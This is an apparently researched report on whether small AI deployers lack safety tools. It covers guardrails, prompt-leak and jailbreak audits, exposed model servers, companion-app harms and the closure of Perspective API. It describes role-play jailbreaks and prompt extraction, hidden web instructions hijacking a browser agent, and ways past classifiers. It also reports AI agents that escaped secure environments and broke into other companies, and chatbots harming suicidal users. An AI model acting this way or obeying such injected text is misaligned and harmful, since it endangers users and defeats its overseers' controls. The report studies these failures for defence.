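The answers about monitoring, the practice closest to safety tooling, are the hardest to interpret. Of all organisations surveyed, 48 percent said they monitored AI systems in production for problems such as errors and misuse. For small organisations, Gradient Flow gives 9 percent in one place and 29 percent in another, both well below the overall figure. Only 30 percent of all organisations had a generative AI system in production, so some of those that reported monitoring must have meant other kinds of AI or exaggerated.

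### What builders say is missing

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that supports open AI, surveyed its members on the state of open-source AI safety in 2024 and what they needed. Spisak, Greco and colleagues report on the 110 responses. Respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10. Their most common request was for better safety evaluations, because they didn't trust the existing benchmarks. Chu and colleagues' audit suggests that this distrust was reasonable. The next most common requests were for automated red teaming and better guardrails.

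About half of the respondents worked at large enterprises, although enterprises made up only 19 percent of the Alliance's members and startups 35 percent, so the ranking gives extra weight to what large companies want. Several of the writers work for companies that publish safety tools, such as Meta and IBM.

The Columbia meeting in November 2024 brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy experts. François and colleagues report that many safety tools duplicate one another and often don't work together, which makes applications slower and more expensive to build. For example, if the tenants' company switches classifiers, it may have to rewrite its code for a new set of categories and choose every threshold again. The problem is worse for developers who use open models, which come with fewer safeguards.

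Participants also wanted more safety benchmarks for other languages and for media such as images and sound. François and colleagues give the example of speech-to-text tools that doctors use to record consultations. Researchers found that these tools had added racial commentary and imaginary treatments to patients' records. A developer who tested such a product only with typed questions would not find this fault.

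The two groups agree partly because they overlap. François and colleagues credit the AI Alliance with identifying some of these problems, and Joe Spisak of Meta contributed to both publications. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys would be.

### Four guardrails for a lesson planner

In September 2024 Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free teaching materials in England, launched Aila, an AI assistant that helps teachers plan lessons for pupils aged 5 to 16. Oak describes in detail how it built Aila's guardrails in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Aila ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has its own safeguards, but Oak did not consider these sufficient for schools. A general-purpose model may, for instance, discuss drugs in a way that suits adults but not eleven-year-olds.

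Oak's first guardrail is a long set of instructions to the model about good teaching and suitable content. If a teacher asks for a lesson on cannabis, the instructions steer the model towards the drug's effects on health, the law and society, at a level suited to the pupils' age.

A separate check screens each teacher's message for malicious or manipulative requests before it reaches the model. If it finds one, it stops the message and alerts Oak's moderation system. Oak blocks users who trigger the check repeatedly.

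A second AI system, the moderation agent, checks each section of the lesson as Aila writes it. The agent doesn't receive the teacher's request or Aila's instructions, so a cleverly worded request can't make it approve something harmful. It scores the section from 1 to 5 in several categories, where 5 means no concern. A lower score in a category such as violence or upsetting language adds a warning for the teacher. In "toxic" categories, such as making weapons or encouraging self-harm, a lower score blocks the lesson, ends the session and alerts Oak's staff.

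The final guardrail is the teacher, who reviews the lesson before any pupil sees it. Hopkins and Booth's warning about deference applies here too, because a busy teacher may trust a lesson that looks finished. But Oak applies three other guardrails before the teacher's review, unlike the companies that relied mainly on their users.

Withholding context from the moderation agent can also make it too strict. If a teacher plans a religious studies lesson called "Weapons of mass destruction" for pupils aged 15 and 16, the agent may rate the title as toxic and end the session. Given the finished lesson on the ethics of such weapons, it might only add a warning. Clark and colleagues discovered this problem when the agent gave complete lessons different ratings than it had given them in live use. They now test lessons one section at a time, as Aila produces them.

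Oak deliberately made the agent oversensitive because some of the pupils are only five. Repeated checks make it more likely that the agent will block a harmless lesson. For example, if a lesson has ten sections and the agent wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless sections, it will block almost 10 percent of harmless lessons. These figures are hypothetical, because Clark and colleagues publish neither a false positive rate nor a detection rate.

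They don't give a budget or staff hours either, but they do describe the work involved. Oak defined each category using its own rules for sensitive lessons and a public benchmark of harmful requests. It compared the agent's ratings with those that subject experts had already given to Oak's lessons, and took part in several red-teaming exercises. It also had Aila generate more than 1,000 test lessons, and after the launch it could draw on 45,000 lessons that users had made. If an expert took five minutes to review each lesson, the test lessons would take 83 hours and the users' lessons 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

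Some cases were still difficult because the model knew nothing about events after its training, such as the 2024 American election, and because schools teach some subjects outside the national curriculum, such as outdoor skills. The generated lessons were also tamer than real ones because no teacher had asked Aila for anything unusual.

Oak has published its test lessons and its code, including the instructions. A small company that makes software for teachers could save weeks by starting from these. It would still need people who can judge what suits a classroom, and if pupils used its product directly, no teacher would make the final check.

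### Advice for an organisation with few resources

Few small companies could repeat all of Oak's work. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that most guidance on AI, including its own earlier recommendations, is presented as universal but assumes abundant resources. It proposes five first steps for small and medium-sized organisations. The table applies these steps to the bicycle shop with the customer-service bot.

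| CSET's step | What the bicycle shop could do |
|---|---|
| Assess whether the organisation is ready | Postpone the bot if neither founder has time to look after it |
| Set rules for employees' own use of AI | Tell helpers not to paste customers' addresses into a personal chatbot |
| Choose a suitable use | Let the bot answer delivery questions and leave complaints to the founders |
| Limit the system | Use a hosted model, let the bot read orders but not issue refunds, and start with a few customers |
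| Choose the most important protections | Read the provider's terms on data, separate the bot from other systems, and test it with realistic and difficult questions |

The fourth step is probably the best value. If the bot has no means of issuing refunds, no prompt can make it issue one, so the founders don't need a classifier to prevent that. They would still have to test whether it promises refunds it can't deliver.

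CSET's advice to use hosted services is also consistent with the argument for built-in safeguards based on Tsoy's model. An organisation that needs close control over its data may still have good reason to run an open model.

CSET also argues that being small has advantages. A founder who answers customers' emails may hear about a bad answer and correct the bot's instructions the same day, while in a large company the complaint may pass through several departments. CSET did not measure whether small organisations do respond faster.

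CSET's advice is mainly for organisations that adopt AI to help their own employees. It recommends caution about automating whole processes and suggests that some organisations should wait, but a startup whose only product is a chatbot can't wait for long. CSET's three priorities (data, infrastructure and testing) also don't include a classifier for users' messages, which such a startup may well need.

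### Do small companies really take less care?

The gap in monitoring between small and large organisations in the Governance Survey could exist even if both were equally careful with their products. Suppose 80 percent of organisations with a live AI system monitor it, whatever their size. If 60 percent of large organisations have a live system but only 15 percent of small ones do, 48 percent of large organisations will report monitoring, compared with 12 percent of small ones. The figures in this example are invented, but in the survey only 4 percent of small organisations had several systems in production, compared with 19 percent of large ones. A fair comparison would include only organisations with a live system.

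Many respondents also don't build applications. In the Governance Survey, 31 percent said their organisation only deployed AI, and 13 percent didn't know whether theirs developed or deployed it. Research on small businesses often concerns ordinary users of AI. The journalist Emily Clark (2026), for example, describes a report by Britain's Federation of Small Businesses on companies that mostly use AI for everyday tasks such as marketing and data analysis. Businesses that use ChatGPT to draft advertisements have little need for red-teaming tools.

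The survey also defines small broadly. A company with 400 employees can have a legal department and a security team. A G7 toolkit sets the upper limit for small and medium-sized companies at 250 employees. The five-person tenants' company might have no governance role because its founder handles every complaint personally. That arrangement could protect users better than a governance office that rarely meets.

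Some small companies may need fewer controls because their products can do less harm. Hopkins and Booth contrast software that estimates home prices with software that recommends shirts. But companies sometimes misjudge their own risk, as the executive at the diagnostics startup did.

Other biases make companies' governance look better than it is. People may say they have a policy because they think they ought to, and those who answer a survey on AI governance are probably more interested in the subject than most. If small companies exaggerate as much as large ones, the gap between them remains, but both are doing worse than they appear. Pacific AI recruited some respondents through its own newsletter and stands to gain if companies think their governance is weak. Gradient Flow says it kept editorial independence, which may protect the analysis but doesn't make the sample representative.

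The gap in formal policies and roles is therefore probably real, but it is weak evidence of a gap in users' safety. Audits of live applications can test users' safety more directly because they don't depend on what a company says about itself.

### The barrier people name most

Developers cite lack of skill and time more often than the other two barriers. In the Governance Survey, 54 percent of small organisations said that pressure to get products to market held back AI governance, and 40 percent cited a lack of budget. Large organisations cited market pressure almost as often, at 49 percent. Among respondents from organisations of all sizes, 34 percent cited a lack of budget and 33 percent a lack of knowledge. Training and organisational support also rank first in the review's counts of papers. Crockett, Gerber and colleagues (2021), in *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions*, similarly blame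 a lack of knowledge, skills and resources for the limited use of published toolkits among small and medium-sized companies.

Price is hard to separate from staff time, because a budget covers both software and staff. An organisation that cites a lack of budget may be unable to afford a tool, or unable to spare a programmer to install a free one. For ordinary text classifiers, a shortage of staff time is the more likely explanation, because their listed prices are low.

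After lack of skill and time, the most common complaint is that the tools don't fit developers' needs. This complaint appears in more than 100 of the reviewed papers. Participants at the Columbia meeting asked for tools that cover other languages and media, and Oak's decision to build its own moderation agent reflects the same problem. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes existing toolkits as useful but often too general for the rules of a particular sector.

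Hardly any developers mention needing a supplier's permission to use a safety tool. Most of the studies concern general policies and fairness toolkits, which don't require it. A developer who has never tried to get a CSAM classifier also wouldn't know that access could be a problem.

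## Measurements of deployed applications and reported incidents

To audit a live application, researchers usually send it the messages that a user or an attacker might send and record the answers.

### Leaked instructions on six platforms

Most AI applications have a *system prompt*, a hidden set of instructions that the developer places before every user's message. The bicycle shop's bot might have one with the refund policy and a list of things the bot must not do. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often outsiders can get an application to reveal these instructions.

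The researchers chose 200 public applications, with varying popularity and types of use, on each of six app-building platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They took attack prompts that security communities had already published and sent each one to every application ten times. If they could reach the developer, they asked whether the leaked text was the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten answers agreed and two researchers confirmed it.

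Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked, or 89 percent. The rate was between 81 and 93.5 percent on every platform.

About 52 percent of the applications that leaked their prompts had an instruction not to reveal them. The exact failure rate of such instructions is unknown because nobody can read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak. But the rate is at least about 80 percent, because even if all 136 had such an instruction, about 553 of the 689 applications with one leaked.

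A leak usually hurts the developer more than the users, because a competitor can copy the application. About 17 of the leaking applications (1.6 percent) had more serious leaks, which exposed secrets such as API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach other services. Another 2.9 percent exposed the developer's personal information, in some cases a home address.

Yang and colleagues also tested defences. Extra instructions gave little protection. Filters that look for leaked text in the answers worked better but made the applications less useful. Their own defence gave good protection and kept the applications useful, but it requires access to the model's weights, so on these platforms only the operator could install it.

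### Custom GPTs and their popularity

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT to which someone has added instructions, documents or connections to other services. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested custom GPTs with seven attacks. The study drew a random sample from a list of 349,000 and found 14,904 still online, but its result counts add up to only about 4,650.

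About 97 percent of the custom GPTs gave instructions for making explosives when the request came in a role-play, and 91 percent wrote a phishing email in the name of a bank. Only 6 percent followed a prompt telling them to ignore all their rules. The paper also reports that 31 percent failed the seven tests, but that can't mean they failed all seven, because only 6 percent failed the test with that prompt.

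This study comes closest to comparing deployers by size, because it ranks the custom GPTs by conversations, ratings and reviews. The less popular ones generally did worse, but over 90 percent at every level of popularity wrote the phishing email. Popularity is a poor measure of a deployer's size, however, since a lone programmer can make a popular custom GPT.

The small differences make sense because all custom GPTs run on OpenAI's models and their creators have no setting for adding a classifier. OpenAI's own models were generally safer than the custom versions on the same prompts, so customisation may have weakened the built-in safeguards. The newest model in that comparison was GPT-4.5, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

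Some failures in custom GPTs are unrelated to safety tools. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined 170 medical custom GPTs that can connect to outside services, and only 73 had a privacy policy that users could open. Ogundoyin and colleagues note that OpenAI requires such a policy before publication. Checking the policy links would therefore probably help more than adding another classifier.

### Model servers open to strangers

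Ollama is a free program that runs an open-weight model and lets other programs send it messages. It has no built-in password. An ordinary installation accepts messages only from the same machine, but a common way of installing it on a server can open it to the internet unless a firewall blocks outside connections.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched for AI servers in FOFA, an index of machines on the internet. On 20 April 2025 they counted 320,102 services running 15 kinds of software, including 155,423 copies of Ollama. They sent requests to a sample of each kind and found that many accepted sensitive commands without a password. The total is a loose measure of AI deployments because it includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that may not be connected to a language model.

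In a newer study, *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet directly for open Ollama servers every day for a year, starting in February 2025. The highest daily count was 16,821, on 25 April 2025, about a ninth of the number in the index five days earlier. An index may keep listing machines after they go offline, and Xu and colleagues scanned from a single location that some networks may have blocked. Whatever the reason for the gap, the index figure is a poor guide to how many servers are open at one time.

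The number of open servers still grew by 53 percent over the year, to 16,059. Their owners rarely fixed known flaws. For each of five such flaws, Xu and colleagues followed servers running a version of Ollama that predated the fix. Depending on the flaw, between 0.4 and 2.9 percent had a fixed version at the same address by the end of the study. Some owners may have moved to a new address with a newer version, and this method would count those servers as having disappeared.

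Neither study recorded who ran the servers. Of the names attached to addresses, 57 percent pointed to cloud or hosting companies and 15 percent to home internet connections. Cloud hosting does not reveal the operator's size, because a five-person company and a bank can both rent cloud servers.

The number of open servers is also a weak measure of harm to the public. A stranger can use the owner's computing power or delete the model, but anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can download it without breaking into a server. The most common model in the scans had 135 million parameters, which is probably too small to help a criminal much. The scans don't show how many of these servers support an application with real users.

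The owner of an open server can close it with a firewall or a settings change, without a safety tool. Ten cloud companies hosted 47 percent of the servers, weighted by days online, so safer default settings at those companies could protect thousands of customers who don't read security guides.

### Flaws in shared components

An application can also inherit flaws from the free software its developer installs. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's public database of security warnings for terms related to language models. They found 295 warnings from January 2025 to January 2026 and sorted 100 of the relevant ones by hand, using a standard list of risks for AI applications.

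| Risk | Share of the 100 warnings |
|---|---|
| Flaws in models, data or software from elsewhere | 44% |
| A model with more power to act than it needs | 20% |
| Prompt injection | 18% |

Thirty-seven warnings belonged to more than one group. The underlying mistakes were mostly familiar, such as running an outsider's text as code. Content classifiers like Llama Guard don't detect such mistakes. Small deployers need to install the repaired version of the software, but the Ollama scans suggest that many people don't.

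The warnings cover only flaws that people have found and reported, so software that attracts more scrutiny may look worse than software nobody has examined. They also don't show how many applications use each component or whether anyone has attacked those applications.

### Companion apps and character platforms

Some studies test the content of answers, which is closer to what a classifier is supposed to control. Companion apps are a common subject because they invite long, personal conversations, often with young people. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. It examines five of the most widely used apps and finds manipulative design and erotic content.

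Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, studied 16 popular websites where users talk to characters that other users have created. On each site, they put 5,000 difficult safety questions to 100 of the most popular characters and the same questions to 100 others. A model trained to judge safety rated 65 percent of the characters' answers unsafe, compared with 18 percent of answers from ordinary language models.

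Many of these sites use models fine-tuned to stay in character and talk more freely, including about sex. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and role-play is a well-known way around them. A villain in a story may need to say unpleasant things, so not every unsafe answer is a mistake. The sites' filters caught little, but it isn't clear how many operators wanted stricter ones.

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared live companion apps and general assistants for Singapore's media regulator, with help from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They had a language model play six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. They tested each product configuration in 120 conversations of 20 turns. A second model counted harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that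 the person's situation was hopeless or taking the place of professional care.

| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

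GPT-5.4, which did the counting, comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, so its counts may be biased towards that model. Outside experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but not the individual verdicts. These weaknesses could change the ranking of products with similar scores, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 10 and 80 percent.

None of these products belongs to a small deployer. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users by 2024, and Grok had 17.8 percent of the US chatbot market in January 2026. Large companies' products can therefore do very badly, though the study doesn't show whether the hundreds of smaller companion apps do better or worse.

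A lack of detection doesn't seem to explain the failures. Grok recognised the danger in 85 percent of its conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them. Crisis referral coverage was 5 percent for the companion apps, compared with 83 percent for the general assistants. OpenAI's free classifier can score a message for self-harm, but someone has to decide that a high score will interrupt the role-play and show a crisis line. Liao and colleagues couldn't tell whether the failures came from training, hidden instructions or product design.

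### How often companies publish safety tests

Outsiders can test only a few products, so they often depend on companies to publish their own results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the newest edition of the index, measures how often companies do this for agents. To compile it, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined public information about 30 agents and asked the developers for corrections.

Only five of the 30 agents had published results from internal safety tests, and three had documented tests by an outside organisation. Four had a report on the safety of the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents had very high levels of autonomy, and only four of those had published safety tests of their behaviour as agents.

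The first edition, by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), covered 67 systems at the end of 2024 and found internal safety results for five and external ones for six. The share with internal results has since risen from 7.5 to 17 percent, but this isn't good evidence of progress because the first edition included 18 academic projects, while the new one has stricter inclusion rules that favour well-known products.

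Those rules also exclude most small deployers. An agent qualifies if its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to certain industry safety groups, or if the agent has at least 10,000 web searches or 20,000 GitHub stars. The low publication rate therefore applies mainly to prominent companies. The same is true of a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). In both cases, companies may have run tests that they never published.

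The Index shows that several companies sell software for building agents and generally offer guardrails as an option that customers are responsible for setting up. A small company that buys such a product may assume that the supplier has already handled safety. HubSpot, a large business software company that could easily afford to buy a safety tool, protects its agents with Purple Llama, Meta's collection of free safety tools.

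### A toy, a travel planner and a browser

Three cases show how far existing tools could have prevented failures in live products. The first involves a small deployer, the Singapore toymaker FoloToy, whose $99 talking teddy bear Kumma ran on an OpenAI model. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had told researchers how to find and light matches and discussed sex in detail. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its policies.

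FoloToy could probably have caught much of the sexual content by converting the bear's speech to text, running a free classifier on it and blocking answers with high scores. The instructions for lighting matches would have been harder to catch, because they are harmless when given to an adult and a general classifier would be unlikely to flag them. FoloToy would have needed a policy written for young children, like the one Oak wrote for Aila, and a classifier that could apply it. Testers posing as children could have found both faults before the toy went on sale. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quotes the company as saying that it restored sales after a week of testing and "reinforcement of our safety modules". If a week was enough, a lack of skill or money probably contributed less to the faults than the decision to sell the bear before testing it properly.

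The second case comes from Yang and colleagues' tests. The developer of a popular travel planner had written the API key for a mapping service into the system prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. This was a configuration mistake, which the developer could have avoided by keeping the key on a separate server that calls the mapping service for the model. A guardrail might have blocked some attempts to extract the prompt, but the key would still have been in it. A free red-teaming tool such as garak might well have revealed the problem.

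The third case involves Perplexity, an AI search company worth billions of dollars. Its Comet browser contains an agent that reads web pages and acts for the user. In 2025 security researchers found that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of the agent, and that a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected. Staufer and colleagues describe these as vulnerabilities that researchers found, not attacks with known victims.

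A classifier would have helped only partly, since Meta's free Prompt Guard 2 missed more than a third of the hidden instructions in Li and colleagues' tests. Perplexity had published research on the problem, so it didn't lack expertise. The design of its Comet browser was the more important cause. Comet continues on its own once it has started, while ChatGPT Agent asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase. An approval step limits the damage even when the classifier misses an attack.

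Even the best-equipped companies make basic security mistakes. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and broke into other companies, including Hugging Face. The incidents involved internal systems rather than products with users, but both companies have more safety tools and staff than any small deployer.

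Three cases can't show how common each cause is. Journalists and researchers also notice some failures more than others. For example, a failure in a talking bear attracts more attention than a bad answer from a tenants' chatbot.

### From failure rates to total harm

Unequal access to safety tools would make AI applications less safe overall only if small deployers' applications failed more often, a lack of tools was part of the reason, and those applications were used enough to affect the total. The field studies were not designed to establish any of this, and few recorded anything about the deployer's size.

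| Study | What the researchers counted | Nearest measure of size |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Applications | Popularity, used to choose the sample |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | Custom GPTs | Popularity, with separate results for each level |
| Hou and colleagues | Services in an index | Hosting company |
| Xu and colleagues | Internet addresses | Type of network |
| Shifat and colleagues | Software components | None |
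| Wei and colleagues | Character platforms | Monthly visits |
| Liao and colleagues | Chatbot products | Market figures for some products |
| Staufer and colleagues | Agents | Minimum size or popularity for entry |

Only the custom GPTs were compared across levels of popularity, and the less popular ones were somewhat worse. This slightly supports the claim, but all the creators had the same tools, so differences in access can't explain the result. The creators of the less popular GPTs may have written worse instructions or spent less time on testing.

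Comparing companion apps with general assistants doesn't isolate the effect of safety tools, because the products also differ in purpose, model and what their customers want. In a fair test, researchers would choose applications with the same purpose and model, give a working guardrail to a random half of the developers, and send the same messages to all the applications.

The strongest support for the claim still comes from controlled tests. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study, a classifier prevented nearly all the harmful answers from a small open-weight model. If many small deployers run such models without a classifier, better access to one could prevent many harmful answers. The Ollama scans show that thousands of people run open-weight models on servers, but not how many offer them to the public or already use a filter.

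Usage matters as much as the failure rate. In Wei and colleagues' list, Character.AI and JanitorAI account for at least 63 percent of visits to the 16 sites, while the six smallest together account for less than 2 percent. Even if those six became perfectly safe, nearly all users of these platforms would notice no change.

For people in crisis too, better tools for small deployers would have to reach a lot of users to matter as much as one large company's decision to change its product. Suppose that 17.8 percent of people in crisis use Grok, in line with its market share, and that 5 percent use small apps that fail 90 percent of the time. Of every 1,000 such people, about 147 would have a seriously harmful conversation with Grok and 45 with a small app. Bringing both down to Claude's rate of 10 percent would prevent 129 of these conversations with Grok and 40 with small apps. The 5 and 90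 percent are invented, and people in crisis may prefer companion apps.

This argument is weaker for harms that require only one unsafe application, such as giving someone usable instructions for a weapon, even if that application receives a low share of visits. None of the field studies measured how often applications give such instructions.

### Evidence on displacement

Displacement could make small deployers matter more than their traffic suggests, and in the earlier example it more than doubled total harm. The studies above contain no direct evidence that misuse moves between applications, because none followed the same users from one to another.

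In a March 2025 report on character chatbots, Graphika, a company that studies online communities, described people on Reddit, 4chan and Discord who teach each other to build potentially harmful characters with open and proprietary models and share ways to get past the filters. This shows that some people want such characters and will work to get them, but someone who can get around a strong model's filter has no need to move to an application with weaker safeguards. Graphika did not count how many people got around filters or moved to such applications.

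Lightly restricted character sites are also popular. JanitorAI had 102.8 million monthly visits in Wei and colleagues' data, about the same as the minimum listed for Character.AI. JanitorAI's users may have left stricter services, but they may equally have started there or use both kinds of service.

FoloToy switched providers after OpenAI suspended it. The company's website said that its teddy bear, Kumma, used a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. OpenAI's suspension therefore did not keep the bear off the market for long. It may still have made the bear safer, since FoloToy reviewed its safeguards at the same time, but nobody has published a comparison of the bear before and after the switch.

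Traffic data could provide a better test. When a large platform tightens its rules, researchers could compare visits to less restricted sites with visits to equally strict ones. If 5 percent of Character.AI's 100 million monthly visits moved to the six smallest sites on the list, traffic at those sites would almost double. But a few hundred people looking for help with fraud or weapons would be too few to show up in these figures. To detect them, providers would have to share data about the users they block.

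## What happened when free tools were offered or withdrawn

When a supplier releases or shuts down a free safety tool, many deployers gain or lose it at a time they didn't choose, and researchers can compare the same applications before and after. This comes closer to an experiment on access than audits of live applications, which can't show whether a lack of safety tools caused the failures they reveal. Google is about to shut down a free classifier that websites have used since 2017, and the nonprofit ROOST has been building a collection of free safety software since 2025.

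### The end of Perspective API

The Google classifier is Perspective API, which the company's subsidiary Jigsaw runs. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score from 0 to 1 for *toxicity*, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) attributes much of Perspective's popularity to price and convenience. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages, and Jigsaw would raise a user's quota on request. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, some of them from the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media.

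According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February, and it isn't helping users move to another service. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and fewer people now want a separate tool for this job. That is plausible, since general-purpose models can also judge comments, but the notice gives no usage figures. Forum owners were discussing the closure by 12 January, so anyone who saw the notice early had almost a year to prepare.

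The timing is awkward for European and British websites because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act impose duties that depend on someone being able to measure harmful content.

The service is still running as of early December, so nobody can yet compare websites before and after they lose it. The clearest evidence so far comes from researchers, who left a public record of how much they relied on it.

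### Research that depended on one company

Hartmann and colleagues searched for papers that used or studied Perspective and found 241.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing it, often against other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Removing toxic text from training data | 29 |
| Criticising the tool itself | 18 |

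Jigsaw sometimes retrained the classifier without numbering the new version or publishing a list of changes. When researchers rescored an old test set with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. A forum that kept the same threshold might have begun flagging far fewer posts without knowing why.

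Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each comment, which its documentation didn't mention. Someone could get abuse past it by starting with a few polite sentences. It did worse in some languages, too. In one test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

The scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted them on a collection in which half of the comments were toxic, and few forums have a share that high. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90 percent chance of toxicity in that collection, the same score would mean about a 16 percent chance in a forum where 2 percent of posts are toxic.

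Despite these faults, Perspective detected hate speech better than academic classifiers in realistic tests, though it still performed poorly. Hartmann and colleagues add that its faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. The closure's effect on a website's safety therefore depends on what replaces Perspective, and a forum that switches to a good current model could end up better protected.

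### What a small forum can switch to

Discourse is free forum software that anyone can run on their own server. Its Perspective plugin could warn people before they posted something toxic and flag posts for moderators. In a Discourse support thread about the plugin, one forum owner wrote that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community and that they had no other toxicity tool. A Discourse staff member replied that this model was several versions old and suggested the current one.

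In January, *Discourse Google Perspective API* (Falco, 2026) advised users to combine Discourse's AI features with its automation tool. Staff now recommend a newer tool, Workflows, in which an administrator connects steps on a screen. For example, a workflow could run each new post through a decision model and send any that fail to a moderator.

Staff describe the decision models as very cheap and included in every hosting plan. But according to Discourse's documentation for Workflows, the tool is available only on the two most expensive plans. The prices in this table come from *Discourse pricing*, a guide by Discourse's competitor Innoloft, and the AI allowances come from Discourse. Each credit covers one token. The last column is based on an assumed 1,000 tokens to check each post, including the forum's instructions.

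| Hosting plan | Monthly price | Workflows | AI credits a day | Posts it could check a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No | 100,000 | 100 |
| Pro | $100 | No | 500,000 | 500 |
| Business | $500 | Yes | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Enterprise | By agreement | Yes | 5 million | 5,000 |

Perspective was free, but a forum on the Pro plan would have to pay $400 more a month to follow the latest advice. A registered American charity would pay $200 more, because it gets half off both plans.

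A forum on its own server avoids this charge because Workflows comes with the free software. It still has to connect and pay for a model, but this can cost little. At the list price of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, checking 3,000 posts a month at 1,000 tokens each would cost about 75 cents, plus a little for the model's output. In Discourse's marketing, the community manager at Sonar Source reported spending 15 cents on more than ten days of AI spam detection. Spam is easier to define than toxicity, and companies choose their most satisfied customers for such quotes, but the amount is consistent with list prices. The extra $400 for a hosted forum mostly buys other features, which the forum may not need.

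Discourse's *Three ways to deploy AI in community platforms and why choice matters* (2026) estimates that connecting a forum to an outside model takes about ten minutes and that the cost of switching providers later is approximately zero. That may be true of the connection, but the forum still has to test its instructions with the new model because they may not work as well as they did with the old one.

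Other free classifiers can also replace Perspective, but each has some drawback. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, covers seven languages. Its developers trained it on data that Jigsaw released, so its definition of toxicity is similar to Perspective's. OpenAI's moderation endpoint leaves users dependent on one company again, and the model behind it can change. A deployer can keep the same version of Llama Guard for years. Hartmann and colleagues found no classifier that combines fixed versions with a clear statement of what it measures and where it stops working.

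### Moving a threshold from one classifier to another

Moderation API, a commercial competitor, is offering help that Jigsaw isn't. *Perspective API alternative* promises customers who book before 31 December that one of the company's engineers will move their connection for free and compare the new scores with their old data. The company obviously wants users who will later pay, but the offer may be a good deal for a forum with no programmer.

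The same page also includes advice for users to keep their old thresholds because both services return scores from 0 to 1. This advice is bad because two classifiers with the same range can still score the same comment differently, for example 0.6 and 0.9.

A forum can choose a new threshold by sending 1,000 of its old posts to both services. If 20 posts scored above the old threshold on Perspective, the owner can start with the score that about 20 posts exceed on the new service. The owner can then read the posts that only one service flagged to see how the two differ. This takes an hour or two, but a forum that waits until January, when Perspective is no longer running, can do it only if it saved its old scores.

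Researchers have the same problem on a larger scale. To help, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public collections. A small deployer could use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective, although the texts may not resemble its own users' messages.

These accounts describe what suppliers recommend and cover only a few individual forums, so they don't show how many websites have switched or how many will have no filter in January. Discourse could use the plugin's data to compare how many posts users report, before and after the closure, in forums that relied on Perspective and in similar forums that never used it. If reports rise only in the first group, the loss of the tool is the likely cause.

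### ROOST and its funders

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) began at Columbia University and launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. Surman and Bdeir write in *ROOST* that Mozilla gave a small grant for the original research and that the Columbia meeting on open models helped set some of ROOST's priorities.

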